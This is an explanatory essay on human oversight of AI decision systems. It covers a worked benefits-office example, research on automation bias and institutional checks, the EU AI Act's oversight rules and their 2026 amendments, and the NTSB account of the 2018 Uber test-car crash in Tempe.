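In the benefits office, handover mostly requires staff. If the system breaks down, three caseworkers who need five minutes per claim can decide 288 of the day's 2,000 claims. Error detection requires them to notice the 20 wrongful refusals. For synergy, the office must also know how well each side would do alone. Suppose caseworkers deciding claims by hand would get 3% wrong, or 60 a day. The system alone gets 20 wrong, so together they must get fewer than 20 wrong. The clerk with the lenient criterion detects most errors, but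 her 202 wrong decisions are more than the system or the caseworkers would make alone.

The aims are ordered by how ambitious they are, but an overseer who can meet a more ambitious aim may not be able to meet a less ambitious one. For example, a clerk may learn to recognise a misread certificate without being able to decide a whole claim herself, so she could detect some errors but not take over.

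Research on whether people reach these aims is mixed. Gaube and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others among the evidence that overseers can fail to detect inaccurate outputs or to intervene effectively. Sterz and colleagues also mention studies in which people did identify a system's errors. They mention a promising way of dividing up the work, in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, that answer takes effect automatically; otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For some tasks, decisions were more accurate when people could choose only from the set than when they could choose freely.

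Giving an overseer less power can therefore improve the results. Aircraft makers have long disagreed about this. According to Laux, Airbus developed "hard" automation, which can override the pilot to prevent human error, while Boeing preferred "soft" automation, which the pilot can override. Sterz and colleagues ask for sufficient causal power, not the most possible, so limiting an overseer's power can be consistent with their view. An office that finds its clerk spoils more decisions than she corrects might let her flag approvals but not reverse them.

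Newer evidence from medicine is less encouraging. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reports an experiment suggesting that physicians may find it difficult to detect when a diagnostic AI system malfunctions. Cognitive forcing, which required participants to make an independent assessment, took longer and did not improve oversight, though earlier research, as Sterz and colleagues summarise it, had suggested that making people think about a case for themselves partly protects them from being swayed by the system. The researchers who ran the experiment caution that the technique may work differently in realistic settings, with more information about the patient or with training that makes the overseer's role clear. They also suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than a busy physician to find malfunctions,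 because they can monitor many cases at once.

Independent assessment may still have a benefit that such an experiment cannot show. The same researchers note that leaving tasks to AI may contribute to deskilling, the loss of abilities people no longer practise, and that assessing cases independently may help preserve those abilities. Bainbridge had expected operators in process plants to lose their skills in this way. If a caseworker's skill declines, she becomes less able to spot the system's errors or take over when it fails, and people may not notice the decline while the system is working.

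The benefits office could check for such a loss by having its caseworkers decide a set of claims without the system when they start, and a comparable set, also without the system, a year later. If they did worse the second time, the cause might be the system, a change in the rules or a harder set of claims. Comparing them with caseworkers who had kept deciding claims by hand would help the office identify the cause. Testing caseworkers only with the system on would not reveal the loss, because they could pass by agreeing with its correct decisions.

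### Wanting to do the job

Fitting intentions depend partly on the overseer's character and partly on what the work is like. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes four workshops with 12 people aged 20 to 32 who had marked students' work in computer science or psychology. They had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each. That is less than 15 seconds per answer, about as long as the clerk in the benefits office has for each letter.

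Most participants started by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the system's. They soon found that they could not finish and that the AI was saving them no work. Participants reported feeling frustrated, bored or useless. One member of a psychology group said that the formatting of the answers had made them fall back into old marking habits, although they knew they were supposed to oversee the AI. Participants later suggested checking only some answers, such as those with full marks or no marks, or those of students who might fail because of a single mistake by the system.

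The participants' aims affected how they felt about the work. One concentrated on answers with full marks, which seemed efficient, but felt bad about taking points away from students. Another looked for students whom the system might fail unfairly, and had a better experience than the rest of the group. Both were trying to do the job properly, but they would have found different errors. An overseer who cares most about protecting students will tend to miss marks that are too generous, just as a sympathetic clerk may never look for wrongful approvals. If the organisation wants to find both kinds of error, it cannot let overseers check only what they find most rewarding.

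The groups then designed interfaces on paper. They wanted to know what their role was, how the AI had reached its marks and where it was uncertain. One participant would have started with the marks in which the AI had least confidence, "where they need me most". Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each mark, so that overseers would not feel obliged to check every one. Participants also wanted contact with other people, and one group designed a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with fellow tutors. Some wanted the AI to appear as a colleague they could talk to, though the researchers warn that a human-like AI may increase bias.

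The study covers a small group of young academics doing an unfamiliar task for 20 minutes. It describes their experiences but does not show whether the interfaces would help them catch more errors. Some of their wishes could conflict with good oversight. If overseers check only the marks the AI is uncertain about, they will miss those it gets wrong with confidence. The benefits office could also review a random sample of the remaining decisions, which would be duller to read but would show how often the AI is confident and wrong.

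### Can people do what the policies ask?

Some critics doubt that better interfaces and training can solve the problem. The best-known argument comes from Ben Green, who had already tested with Yiling Chen how algorithmic risk assessments affect people's decisions. In 2022 he examined 41 policy documents from around the world and found, as Sterz and colleagues report, that they call for limits on fully automated decisions and emphasise the need for human discretion. According to Laux, Green concluded from empirical research that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight functions these policies assign to them. They rely on algorithms too much or too little, and are bad at judging how accurate an algorithm's predictions are. Green also takes up Bainbridge's objection that organisations install a machine because it outperforms people, then ask people to correct it. He doubts that training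 can make people able to do the oversight that policies require.

Even if an overseer does no harm, a policy that requires human oversight can create a false sense of security, and critics fear that it legitimises flawed systems. The director of the benefits office might not have dared to introduce a system that wrongly refuses 20 people a day if he couldn't say that a human would check its decisions.

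Green therefore wants public institutions to justify an algorithmic system in writing before they adopt it. If they propose human oversight, they should have empirical evidence that it works, and if there is none, they should run experiments in which people work with the algorithm. In the benefits office, a trial with 2,000 old claims would have revealed the 198 false alarms before any letters went out. The director would then have had to improve the oversight or justify the system without it.

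Sterz and colleagues warn against rejecting human oversight because it sometimes fails. They point to the studies in which people found errors, and argue that a productive discussion of oversight requires a clear idea of what makes it effective. On their account, the failures Green describes may show only that many overseers lacked one of the four conditions. They also report hopes that people judge single or unusual cases better than AI systems do. This weakens Green's point about better-performing systems, because a system can be more accurate overall and still make errors that a person would easily recognise. For example, a caseworker who gets 3% of claims wrong may still know what a certificate means when the system misreads it.

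This reply shows that oversight could work, but Green wants an institution to demonstrate that its own arrangement does. An office can use the four conditions to plan the trial he calls for. If the clerk misses errors, the office can find out whether she lacked the information, the time or a working button. However, Langer and colleagues call such tests resource-intensive, and a small office may not be able to afford them for every system it buys.

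### Institutions that expect overseers to err

Laux agrees with Green that the solution lies in the design of institutions, and he supports the demand for a written justification. But he sees a limit to what experiments can prove. People can agree relatively easily that fewer injuries are better, but they may disagree about whether an algorithm's decisions are fair. Reporting that an overseer has been proved to protect fundamental rights could create an illusion of certainty. In the benefits office, the trial could show how many people the clerk helps to get the money the law grants them, but not whether the two districts should have the same refusal rate.

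Laux therefore looks for arrangements that make sense even if overseers are incompetent or have bad incentives, and he takes democracy as his model. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that citizens can trust a democratic system because it institutionalises distrust, for example by holding regular elections and letting courts check the government. Laux condenses Sztompka's 12 principles into six for human oversight. He had public institutions in mind, so the six principles fit the benefits office well. In "limited competence", "competence" means an institution's powers, not its skill.

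| Principle | What it could mean in the benefits office | Possible drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | The office gives its reasons for using the system and evidence that its overseers are up to the job | People may disagree about what counts as a good result |
| Periodical mandates | The outside auditor serves for a fixed term, so she has less reason to please whoever pays her | She leaves when she has just learned how the system works |
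| Collective decisions | Several caseworkers decide doubtful claims together | A group can amplify its members' mistakes |
| Limited competence of institutions | No single body controls all audits, and auditors can check each other | It is hard to justify giving power to a less skilled body |
| Justiciability and accountability | Claimants can appeal, and can take the office to court | They can use these rights only if they learn how the oversight failed |
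| Transparency | The office discloses whether people really review refusals, and how well they do it | Claimants may not understand what it publishes |

Laux expects all of the principles to help against bad incentives where they apply, but he is less sure that they make overseers more competent. Fixed terms may make overseers less competent, so he suggests combining some rotation with a minimum level of skill.

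Collective decisions can be worth the effort, but the number of people and the voting rule matter. Laux thinks that two people are almost always too few to gain much from pooling their judgements. Suppose two clerks work independently, and each recognises 80% of the wrongful refusals but mistakenly overturns 10% of the rightful ones. If either can overturn a refusal, they catch more of the wrongful refusals than one clerk would, but they also overturn 19% of the rightful ones. If both have to agree, they overturn only 1% of the rightful refusals but catch only 64% of the wrongful ones. Three such clerks who decide by majority do better than a single clerk on both counts. They would catch about 90% of the wrongful refusals (about 18 of the 20) and overturn about 3% of the rightful ones (about eight of the 280).

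The office would then need more than nine full-time clerks for the refusals alone, instead of just over three. As with two readers, the gain depends on them working independently, so they should not discuss a file before voting. Laux adds that diversity can help, because people with different experience are less likely to share biases.

Institutional distrust does not solve every problem Green raises. If nobody could recognise the system's errors, using three clerks instead of one, or rotating them, would not help. Transparency would at least expose the failure, and Laux wants technical standards to require organisations to disclose how well their overseers perform.

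Such figures could lead to opposite conclusions. If the office reported that its clerk turns 20 wrong decisions into 202, a critic might demand that it stop using the system, while the director might propose to save money by removing the clerk. Laux recognises that his principles could encourage a contest between humans and machines, but insists that he does not intend them as a case for abolishing human control. For Green, a director who removed the clerk would still have to justify a system that wrongly refuses 20 people a day, and could no longer do so by telling the public that a human will catch the mistakes.

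## How does the EU AI Act answer the three questions?

In the European Union, the director of the benefits office will soon be unable to remove the clerk without appointing another overseer. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those that decide who receives benefits. Article 14 sets out what the provider must do to make oversight possible, and Article 26 requires the deployer to appoint the overseers. The two articles are fairly detailed about what overseers must be able to do but brief about when they do it, and they split responsibility for who does it between the provider and the deployer.

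### What: reducing risk, with five abilities

Under Article 14(2), human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when people use a system as intended and when they misuse it in foreseeable ways. Leaving a human formally in charge is therefore unlikely to satisfy Article 14 if that person does not reduce any risk. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) point out in *Better together?* that the Act does not name human autonomy as a purpose of oversight, although earlier EU policy documents did.

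Under Article 14(2), oversight matters particularly where risks persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data, documentation and accuracy. Langer and colleagues report that a working group at the Dagstuhl seminar similarly saw oversight as the last layer of risk mitigation. The provider of the benefits system cannot excuse an avoidable error rate by pointing to the clerk's oversight, because the accuracy requirement applies to the system itself.

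The Act does not specify what overseers should watch. Oversight only has to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Article 14(4) is more concrete about abilities. The provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers can do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

| Ability in Article 14(4) | What it could mean in the benefits office |
|---|---|
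| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation | The clerk knows that the system misreads some medical certificates, and the engineer notices when refusals rise |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | The clerk knows that she may believe a refusal because the system proposed it |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether "90% confident" means that nine in ten such refusals are right |
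| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can decide a claim by hand, or pay someone the system has refused |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | The supervisor can stop the letters without losing the day's claims |

Corrêa and colleagues sort the five abilities into abilities to understand and abilities to act. These two groups roughly match epistemic access and causal power, two of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight. The list does not include another of those conditions, fitting intentions, so a clerk who knowingly signs wrongful refusals could have all five abilities.

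The "safe state" in (e) makes most sense for machines. Stopping a factory robot keeps it from injuring anyone, but stopping a benefits system leaves claimants without payments. Participants at the Dagstuhl seminar who discussed recruitment platforms were unsure what a safe state means when a system does not work in real time. The office might define it as continuing existing payments while caseworkers decide urgent claims by hand.

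Overseers' ability to understand a system depends on other parts of the Act. Article 12 requires logs, and Article 13 requires output that deployers can interpret and instructions that describe the oversight measures. Corrêa and colleagues warn that people often take an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, without examining the explanation, and may trust the system more just when it is malfunctioning. The Act's transparency rules do not take this into account.

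### When: while the system is in use

Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee high-risk systems "during the period in which they are in use". The provider has to prepare for this before putting a system on the market. It can build measures into the system, such as a button that holds a letter back, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a second reading of refusals. The Act therefore treats design work as enabling oversight, much as researchers do when they confine oversight to run time.

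Anne Lauber-Rönsberg reads the Act in this narrow way in the Dagstuhl report by Langer and colleagues. In her reading, oversight has to take place during use, and the overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation. She lists re-examining a contested decision among the wider forms of human involvement.

But "in use" can be read in more than one way. When an auditor reviews last month's refusals, the letters have gone out, but the system is still deciding new claims. Article 14(4)(d) also mentions reversing an output, which often means undoing something that has already taken effect, as when an auditor gets a wrongly refused claimant paid.

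The technical standard for Article 14 may settle some of this. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard that the German standards body has put out for comment, lists three kinds of oversight measure: retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. It also has clauses on how quickly someone must react and on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. If the final version keeps the list, retrospective review will be a recognised form of oversight under the Act. The benefits office could sensibly start with the reaction time. A letter printed at noon and posted at five gives the clerk five hours to react, but she would need a different arrangement if the system paid or refused people instantly.

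Corrêa and colleagues also criticise the Act for not regulating how long oversight should last.

### Who: the provider equips, the deployer appoints

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people ("natural persons") with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They may be employees who use the system in their own work or people from outside the organisation. A caseworker can therefore both use and oversee the benefits system, although combining the two roles creates conflicts. *Judges-in-the-loop?* observes that courts may likewise ask judges who use a decision support system to oversee it.

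The Act does not explain how much support is necessary. The clerk with 14 seconds per letter may have the competence, training and authority to hold a letter back, but not the time to find out whether she should. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26(2) must be read with Article 14. On that reading, time is part of the necessary support, because without it she cannot monitor or correctly interpret anything.

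Corrêa and colleagues count the provider and the deployer as overseers, as well as the people the deployer appoints. This stretches the word "overseer", since neither organisation itself looks at a file, but it highlights how much the appointed people depend on both. The provider decides which oversight measures a system needs, and the deployer largely carries them out. The provider of the benefits system may never have seen the certificates that local doctors use, and the office that sees them every day has little say in the design.

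The Act does not expressly require the provider and the office to work out the oversight measures together before the office starts using the system. Once the system is in use, Article 72 obliges the provider to monitor it, and the provider can then learn from the office how well the measures work. Corrêa and colleagues want this exchange to start earlier. They also argue that the deployer's freedom to organise oversight, which Article 26(3) protects, comes with a duty to test the overseers' tasks before assigning them. Otherwise the appointed people, "the last and weakest link in the oversight chain", may take the blame for an arrangement they did not design.

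Enqvist had seen a related danger in the Commission's proposal, that of trusting providers too much to secure the infrastructure for oversight. She still described the proposal as the first general and sharply worded requirement for human oversight of AI in European law.

The adopted text meets this criticism in part. The 2021 proposal called for competence, training and authority only in a recital, an introductory passage that helps interpret a law but creates no duty by itself. Article 26(2) now requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have all three, as well as the necessary support. The office can no longer excuse bad oversight by saying that it followed the provider's instructions if it gave the job to someone without the time or authority to do it. Article 14, however, still addresses only the provider. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the negotiators discussed shifting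 a significant part of oversight to users and deployers, but that the final wording of Article 14 does not reflect this.

### Two people to confirm one match

Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification, in which a system recognises people from a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

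The double check fits badly with the view that oversight is only corrective. In Baum and Laux's terms, the two verifiers are gates. Without them, the system still produces matches, but nobody may act on those matches. Yet the rule is in the Act's article on human oversight, and it requires the oversight measures to ensure that the double check takes place.

Baum and Laux could answer, as they could for the careful clerks, that the verifiers oversee when they correct the system's matches. But then someone whose approval is required can also be an overseer, and the Act seems to use "oversight" in this broader sense. Article 14(4) requires only a switch, and Article 14(5) adds two gates where lawmakers thought a mistake would be especially harmful.

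The draft standard separates the roles somewhat more than the Act does. DIN's list of contents calls people who intervene in a system "designated persons" and people who check biometric matches "manual reviewers", but it puts both under the heading of human oversight.

Adding a second verifier lets fewer wrong matches through. For example, if ten of 100 matches are wrong, and each verifier mistakenly confirms 20% of the wrong matches and correctly confirms 95% of the right ones, one verifier would let through two wrong matches on average. Two who judge independently would let through an average of 0.4, or two in every 500 matches. However, they would confirm only about 81 of the 90 right matches, compared with about 86 for one verifier. Each verifier has a veto, which protects the person whom the system has mistaken for someone else. This is different from pooling their judgements, which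 Laux doubted would help two people much.

The word "separately" matters because the gain disappears if the second verifier just follows the first. The draft standard has one clause on mechanisms to keep the reviewers independent, and another on using technical means to stop a system from releasing matches that nobody has reviewed.

The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. People whom a system misidentifies may have the most to lose in these fields. The rest of Article 14 still applies there, but it does not guarantee that even one person confirms each match.

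### Where nobody has to oversee

The duty in Article 26 does not apply to private users, such as a father who lets his daughter talk to a smart toy. If the toy counts as a high-risk system and has no deployer, the provider cannot leave oversight measures for a deployer to carry out. It can only build measures into the toy, such as a limit on what it may talk about or a working off switch.

Another gap concerns systems that help with a sensitive decision without making it. Article 6(3) exempts some systems used in fields such as education, credit or public services from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk. One of the conditions is that the system is only "intended to perform a preparatory task". The exemption does not cover systems that profile people. The duty to provide oversight does not apply to exempt systems, because they are not classified as high-risk.

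A provider could rely on this for a tool that summarises claimants' files and leaves every decision to a caseworker. If the tool leaves out a medical certificate, the caseworker may refuse the claim based on the summary. The claimant suffers the same harm as if the system had refused the claim itself, and nobody had a duty to monitor the tool for such omissions.

Laux and Ruschemeier object similarly to another exemption, for systems that are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Automation bias may lead people to rely on a system that is only meant to support them, and it is hard to prove that a decision was free of its influence. The provider also decides for itself whether the exemption applies, and no authority reviews that decision before the system goes on the market. They suggest letting providers claim an exemption only after checking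 their systems against the Act's provision on automation bias.

### Being aware of a bias

That provision, Article 14(4)(b), is to Laux and Ruschemeier's knowledge the first rule in EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. It names only automation bias, although the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, can also impair an overseer's judgement. They found little in the Act's legislative history to explain the choice.

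The rule requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a paragraph in the manual is not enough, because Article 14 demands effective oversight and a warning that changes nothing does not make oversight effective. Some measures reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it. If the clerk had five minutes per file instead of 14 seconds, she would have a better chance of checking the system's reasoning, even if she had never heard of automation bias.

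Their main complaint is that Article 14 makes only the provider responsible, although the deployer also controls factors that can contribute to the bias. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls the workload, the training and the working environment. They think Article 26(2) could plausibly be interpreted as extending the duty to deployers, to the extent that deployers control the causes, but a court might not accept that interpretation.

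The focus on one bias may also lead providers to overcorrect. A provider that fears a fine could design the system to cast doubt on its own outputs, so that nobody can accuse it of encouraging blind trust. This would harm the deployer and the affected people. In the benefits office, a warning on every file might make the clerk intervene on slight suspicion, and a clerk who did that with all 2,000 decisions ended up with ten times as many errors as she started with. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this, if they would rather tolerate human mistakes than let decision-making power shift to machines.

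The rule would also be difficult to enforce. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single wrongful refusal does not show why the clerk signed it. She may have trusted the system, been tired or misunderstood the law. Proving a bias usually takes many decisions, and recreating the clerk's work as an experiment after the event would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the conditions she worked under. The times recorded for her decisions would be useful evidence. A log of 2,000 approvals in eight hours, for example, would strongly suggest that she was not paying attention.

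For some decisions, nobody can say what an unbiased overseer would have decided. The provider may have set a statistical threshold for fairness, while EU discrimination law relies more on context and judicial judgement. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the overseer has to consider the law even if the system meets the provider's threshold. An inspector checking whether the overseer deferred too much to the system then has no agreed right answer to compare with the overseer's decision.

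### Checklist or experiment

The same problem affects anyone who has to test compliance before something goes wrong. In their paper on such tests, Langer and colleagues say a checklist might cover, for example, whether someone has told the overseer about her tendency to trust AI outputs too much, whether she has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button.

The benefits office could meet all three requirements on the checklist with a clerk who signs everything unread. The checklist could also cover the maximum length of a shift, the skills she needs or the number of files per hour, but it has no natural end point. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, and an organisation could justify whatever it did as the best option available.

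Experiments can test the assumptions behind the checklist. Researchers can record how many errors overseers catch and compare different interfaces or ways of explaining outputs. To measure automation bias, the benefits office could give 20 caseworkers 50 old claims each, all from people who were entitled to money. Ten caseworkers would see only the files, and the other ten would also see a wrongful refusal by the system for each claim. If the first group wrongly refused three claims on average and the second refused 15, the difference of 12 would indicate how strongly the system had misled the second group.

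At five minutes per claim, this takes more than 83 hours of caseworkers' time. A realistic version would take longer, because the office would have to mix in correct outputs to keep the caseworkers from soon noticing that the system was always wrong. The office would also need someone who can design the study and interpret its results. It is unclear how often it would have to repeat the experiment, for instance after each update or whenever new caseworkers arrive. Results from one setting also may not carry over to another. Someone overseeing autonomous vehicles may have to stay alert for long periods, whereas someone overseeing credit decisions may need training in ethical reasoning.

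*Human oversight done right*, a policy brief on the proposed Act, called for empirical tests of whether human oversight is suitable for preventing harm. Article 14 as adopted requires effective oversight but does not prescribe such tests. Laux and Ruschemeier think the cost makes it unlikely that lawmakers or standards bodies would require them for every high-risk system.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, with an experiment where a checklist gives no clear result. To help decide when an experiment is needed, the office could easily check its logs for how long the clerk spends on each file and how often she disagrees with the system. If she spent 14 seconds on each file and never disagreed in a month, for example, that would be enough to fail her oversight without an experiment. Spending five minutes on each file and holding back 20 letters a day would not be enough to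 pass it, because she might be holding back the wrong letters, so an experiment would then be worth running.

### The position in October 2026

The office still has time to arrange all this. The high-risk obligations were originally due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new dates, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS lists them, are:

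| Systems | Obligations apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| AI covered by the product-safety laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Late standards were one reason for the delay. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that, according to the compromise text behind the Omnibus, they were among the factors that made compliance more burdensome than expected.

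The standard on human oversight is still a draft and may change. In December 2025, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), expected a single document on logging, transparency and human oversight. Oversight now has its own part. DIN published a draft of it on 7 August 2026, with a public enquiry until 7 October. Once the European Commission cites a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows it meets the requirements it covers. A separate international document, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), had its own enquiry, which ended in February 2026.

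The European draft may address part of Laux and Ruschemeier's criticism, because it has a clause on testing for automation bias as well as one on awareness. They had proposed that the standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that providers, and ideally deployers, would have to keep up with new findings on all relevant biases.

The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the Commission has drafted guidelines on which systems are high-risk and on the Act's transparency duties. The classification guidelines matter for oversight because they affect how broadly providers can interpret exemptions such as the one for preparatory tasks. AESIA has published practical recommendations on oversight for organisations to use until the harmonised standards are ready.

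The benefits office should also ask its provider when the system first went on the market, because the Act has a grace period for existing systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Omnibus clarifies which existing systems qualify.

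## Who oversees an autonomous vehicle, and when?

A person overseeing a moving car has little time to decide whether to brake. At 45 miles per hour (72 km/h), the car travels 20 metres every second. Companies that build and run autonomous vehicles therefore divide oversight among several people, some of whom never sit in the car. The AI Act's article on human oversight does not apply directly to cars, because the Act leaves them to the EU's vehicle-safety legislation.

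| Person | What she does | When she can act | User or overseer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger in a robotaxi | Chooses a destination and can call for help | During the ride, but without any controls | User |
| Driver expected to take over | Lets the car drive, and takes the wheel if it asks her to or makes a mistake | During the drive, if she notices in time | User who does some of an overseer's work |
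| Safety operator in a test car | Watches the road and takes control in an emergency | During the drive | Overseer |
| Remote supervisor of a fleet | Deals with problems that vehicles refer to her | After a vehicle has asked | Overseer, if she also has to watch for risks |
| Engineer | Sets limits, such as how hard the car may brake | Before the drive, and again after reviewing it | Overseer on the broader definitions |

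The driver is the hardest to classify. She can brake or steer at any time, so she has more power over the car than the remote supervisor. But Gaube and colleagues count someone as an overseer only if an organisation has assigned and trained them, and nobody appoints the owner of a private car. Baum and Laux place her on the loop if she can take over when the system malfunctions. Their definition of an overseer also requires systematic preparation, and a driving licence shows only that she can drive a car herself.

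### Lane changes, routes and emergency braking

One person can have several roles in the same car. In Baum and Laux's example, the driver is a gate for lane changes, because the car stays behind a lorry if she ignores its request to confirm the change. She is a switch for the route, because the car takes a detour if she ignores its plan to drive around traffic. She is also a gate for the destination, which she has to enter.

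Emergency braking happens too fast for a person to confirm or veto it. If the car had to wait for confirmation, it would hit whatever was in front of it before the person decided. If it allowed two seconds for a veto, it would travel another 40 metres at 45 mph before it began to slow down. People can instead set the conditions for braking beforehand, which is Baum and Laux's anticipatory mode of oversight. They mention the system's sensitivity and the distance at which it reacts, which someone might adjust within limits fixed by law.

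The engineer who sets the threshold for braking has to choose between errors. A very sensitive car brakes for a drifting plastic bag and may be hit from behind, while a less sensitive one may not brake for a pedestrian. The clerk in the benefits office faces the same choice but can reconsider it with each file, whereas the engineer's choice applies to every journey until somebody revises it.

The example covers only one of the two ways braking can go wrong. When a car brakes needlessly, it does so before anyone can react to stop it. But a failure to brake may take several seconds to develop, and someone watching the road can see it coming. Uber relied on a person to do this when it tested its cars in Tempe, Arizona.

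### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. A safety operator sat behind the wheel. She had completed at least three weeks of training and had driven the test route 73 times with the system in control. Her instructions were to watch the road, keep her hands just above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency.

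The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | The driving system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
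| 5.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between "other" and "vehicle" | Is looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Is looking down |
| 1.5 | Returns to "other" and plans to steer around her | Is looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, registers an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Is looking down |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gently | |
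| 0.02 | | Turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h) | |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software also stopped using her earlier positions. It predicted that an object with no position history would stay still, and that a vehicle in the next lane would continue along that lane. Neither prediction put her in the car's path until she was almost in front of it. Yet Uber knew about the hazard and had left it to the operators. Their training included practice with dummies that stepped into the road, and they told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers.

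Uber had also limited the system's emergency braking to 0.71 g, although the car could manage about 0.92 g on that road. If preventing a collision required harder braking than this, the system waited one second to rule out a false alarm or let the operator take over. It did not tell her that the second had begun. If the collision was still unavoidable within the limit afterwards, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking as hard as it could to soften the impact. Uber had chosen this design because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. It accepted that the system would miss more emergencies, and relied on the operator to catch them.

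According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond, and could have stopped in time by braking fully about two seconds before impact. The system registered the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and alerted the operator a second later. An operator who waited for the alert would have reacted too late, so avoiding the collision depended on her already watching the road.

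The backup driver's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down, including once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where it later hit Herzberg. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no interaction. According to Billeaud (2023), in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, her lawyers said instead that she was looking at a work messaging program on one phone while the show played on another, on the passenger seat.

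The streaming had started before the car reached a public road, so Bainbridge's half-hour limit on visual attention doesn't explain this lapse. Her attention may have slipped over months instead. The NTSB calls prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system too little, usually because it seldom fails. It cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when they are rare. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

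### What Uber had removed

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. The driver watched the road, and the second person recorded anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then had the driver do the recording too, on a simpler tablet, and used the freed staff to test more cars. The NTSB considers that the second person had also been a safeguard, who might have spotted a hazard and whose presence reminded the driver to watch the road.

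A camera filmed the operator, so somebody could have checked whether she was watching the road. Uber's Tempe centre had 254 operators and 16 supervisors, who rarely looked at the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, in less than a year Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. Uber had rewarded her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

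Volvo had built the car with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path with its systems switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and struck her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors and came from the manufacturer, but in track tests by the British organisation Thatcham Research, a standard Volvo also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

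When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had fixed both technical problems and kept Volvo's systems on. It had also removed the one-second wait, put a second person back in the car, and installed a camera that alerted the operator and sent a report to a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds. It tested at no more than 25 mph and reported no increase in false alarms at that speed. Uber made these changes only after someone had died, although they are the kind of revision that Baum and Laux's anticipatory mode calls for.

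### Was the operator a moral crumple zone?

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risks poorly, overseeing its operators ineffectively and lacking measures against complacency. The other contributing factors it listed were where Herzberg crossed the road and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The board investigates accidents to improve safety and does not determine liability.

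Of these parties, only the operator was prosecuted. Prosecutors in Maricopa County had worked with Uber before, so they passed the charging decision to a neighbouring county. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found no basis for holding the company criminally liable and returned the case. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. As Billeaud reports, the prosecutor told the court that the operator had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer argued that, with no second employee in the car, a crash had only been a matter of time.

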